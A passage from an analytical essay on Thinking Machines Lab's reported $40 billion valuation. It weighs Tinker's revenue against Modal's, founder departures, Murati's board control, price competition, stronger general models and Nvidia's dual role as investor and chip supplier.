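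At Modal's multiple, a business with $300 million in revenue would be worth at most $4.7 billion. If an investor also valued the lab's research at $6 billion, the price of all of Flapping Airplanes, the total would be less than $11 billion, about a quarter of $40 billion. Even with $500 million in revenue, the total would be about $14 billion.

This calculation is crude. The lab has already trained and released several large models, so its research may well be worth more than a younger company's, and Tinker may be growing faster than Modal. But the gap of $26 billion or more shows how much of the price depends on expectations. An investor would have to believe that Tinker will become several times larger than Modal is today, or that the lab's models will lead to another large business.

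The Decoder reported in January that the lab was also planning a consumer voice assistant, which could become such a business. If it succeeded, Tinker's current revenue would be a poor guide to the lab's value. The assistant would also put the lab in competition with much larger companies, and investors have no sales figures for it on which to base a forecast.

### Departures from the lab

The lab has lost most of its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026, Murati announced that the lab had parted ways with Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer. Less than an hour later, an OpenAI executive said that Zoph and Luke Metz were returning to OpenAI (Axios, *Mira Murati locks in massive Nvidia compute deal*, 2026). *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described three members of the founding team,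 including Schoenholz, leaving for OpenAI that week.

Lilian Weng stepped down in July for health reasons, and OpenAI rehired her two days later, according to The Next Web. Of the six founders, only Murati and John Schulman, the chief scientist, remain. The Next Web names the departures as one reason the $50 billion talks failed.

Business Insider counted about 13 departures from the founding team by May 2026, roughly a third of its members. The lab as a whole grew from about 30 employees in early 2025 to roughly 120 in March 2026 and more than 150 by June. Стаценко reported that a third of "the team" had left, which could be misread as a third of the workforce. A source close to the company told Axios in March that it had hired more people from leading AI labs than it had lost to rivals.

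The lab has also kept releasing models since Zoph left. It put Soumith Chintala, a co-creator of the widely used AI software library PyTorch, in charge of technical work, then released two Inkling models in July and two Inkling 2 models in November. Zoph has already left OpenAI for Google, which suggests that any company would struggle to keep researchers like him.

These replies largely answer the fear that the lab could no longer build anything. They are less convincing about its longer-term prospects, because a growing headcount doesn't show whether the newcomers are as capable as those who left. Keeping good researchers is also expensive. A package of $200 million over four years costs $50 million a year, a sixth of the lab's revenue if that is $300 million. The lab can pay partly in shares, but this works only if employees believe the shares will rise, so a failed funding round could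 cause more departures.

Losing founders makes the price more dependent on Murati. Before the first round closed, Palazzolo and Mascarenhas reported in *Thinking Machines Lab CEO Has Unusual Control in Andreessen-Led Deal* that she might have unusual control even compared with other founders who hold special voting shares. According to The Next Web, she can outvote the rest of the board on major corporate decisions. This could help the lab keep to a long-term plan under pressure from investors, but it also gives them little power to change the plan if they come to think it is wrong.

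### Cheaper competitors

Customers can move their Tinker scripts to rented GPUs with free software such as SkyRL, and renting is also cheaper for small models. Investors would not normally pay more than 100 times revenue for a product that is easy to copy and leave.

Tinker has some protection from competition because it saves customers engineering time, especially on the largest models. But other companies can rent out the same GPUs and employ engineers to manage them. Competition therefore threatens the valuation more by holding down prices than by drawing customers away. If Tinker's revenue is $300 million, reaching $2 billion at current prices would require 6.7 times the current sales volume. If prices halved, it would require more than 13 times the current volume.

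The lab has cut some output prices by half or more since the summer. This could be a good sign if its costs have fallen too, because lower prices make reinforcement learning affordable for more customers, but it would be a bad sign if the lab was mainly matching competitors. Outsiders can't tell which is true without figures for its costs. The March agreement with Nvidia makes the difference more important, since a company that has committed to a large amount of computing may have to keep its machines busy even at low prices.

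### Better general models

If a new model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic does a task as well as a customer's fine-tuned model without custom training, the customer could cancel its next training run. This would be a more serious problem for Tinker than a cheaper competitor, because Tinker couldn't solve it by cutting prices.

The open-weight models that customers train on Tinker are improving too. When a better one appears, a customer can reuse its training data and tests with the new model. This can increase Tinker's revenue, because the customer pays for training again. The Bridgewater results also suggest that a general model can't learn a company's private preferences just by becoming more capable.

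However, a stronger general model may need only clear instructions to follow those preferences, and better prompts also helped a great deal at Bridgewater. Custom training seems safest where the knowledge is private, instructions can't fully express it, and the company performs the task often enough to benefit from a cheaper model. Many businesses have such tasks, but the $40 billion price requires them to be common enough to support billions of dollars in spending. The published customer results are too few and too selective to show whether they are.

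A buyer could get better evidence from what Tinker's customers do after a major model release. If most of them retrained on a newer open model within a few months of GPT-6 Astra's arrival, demand would look durable. If many stopped training, Tinker's first year of growth would be a poor basis for predicting the next. The lab can check this in its own accounts, and investors negotiating a $5 billion round would have good reason to ask for the figures.

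### Nvidia as investor and supplier

Nvidia would provide $2.5 billion to $3 billion of the new money under the terms reported in September, and the lab plans to spend part of the round on computing. The Next Web argues that Nvidia is in effect funding demand for its own chips. It notes that Nvidia also backed Nscale, another company that buys its chips, two days after the updated report.

If Nvidia invests $2.5 billion and the lab spends all of it on renting machines with Nvidia chips, some of the money returns to Nvidia when the data centre's owner buys those chips. Nvidia then has higher sales and about 5.6% of the lab, although Tinker's customers may not have paid for any of the additional computing. If customers later pay for it, this is ordinary supplier financing, much like a manufacturer lending a customer the money to buy its machines. Otherwise, Nvidia's stake in the lab loses value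 and Nvidia also loses future chip sales.

Nvidia's investment is therefore weaker evidence for the price than the same sum from an investor that doesn't sell chips. If the deal brought Nvidia an extra $1 billion in profit from chips, Nvidia could overpay for its shares by nearly that much and still profit overall. This matters less if other customers would have bought the same chips anyway, because Nvidia would then gain little by supporting this one.

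Accel's role is the best argument against the suspicion that Nvidia is setting an artificial price. Accel would lead the round, and it doesn't sell chips. It has owned shares in the lab since the first round, so it also benefits from a higher valuation, but it would be risking new money at $40 billion. The amount that Accel and the other financial investors contribute would be better evidence of confidence in Tinker than the size of the whole round.
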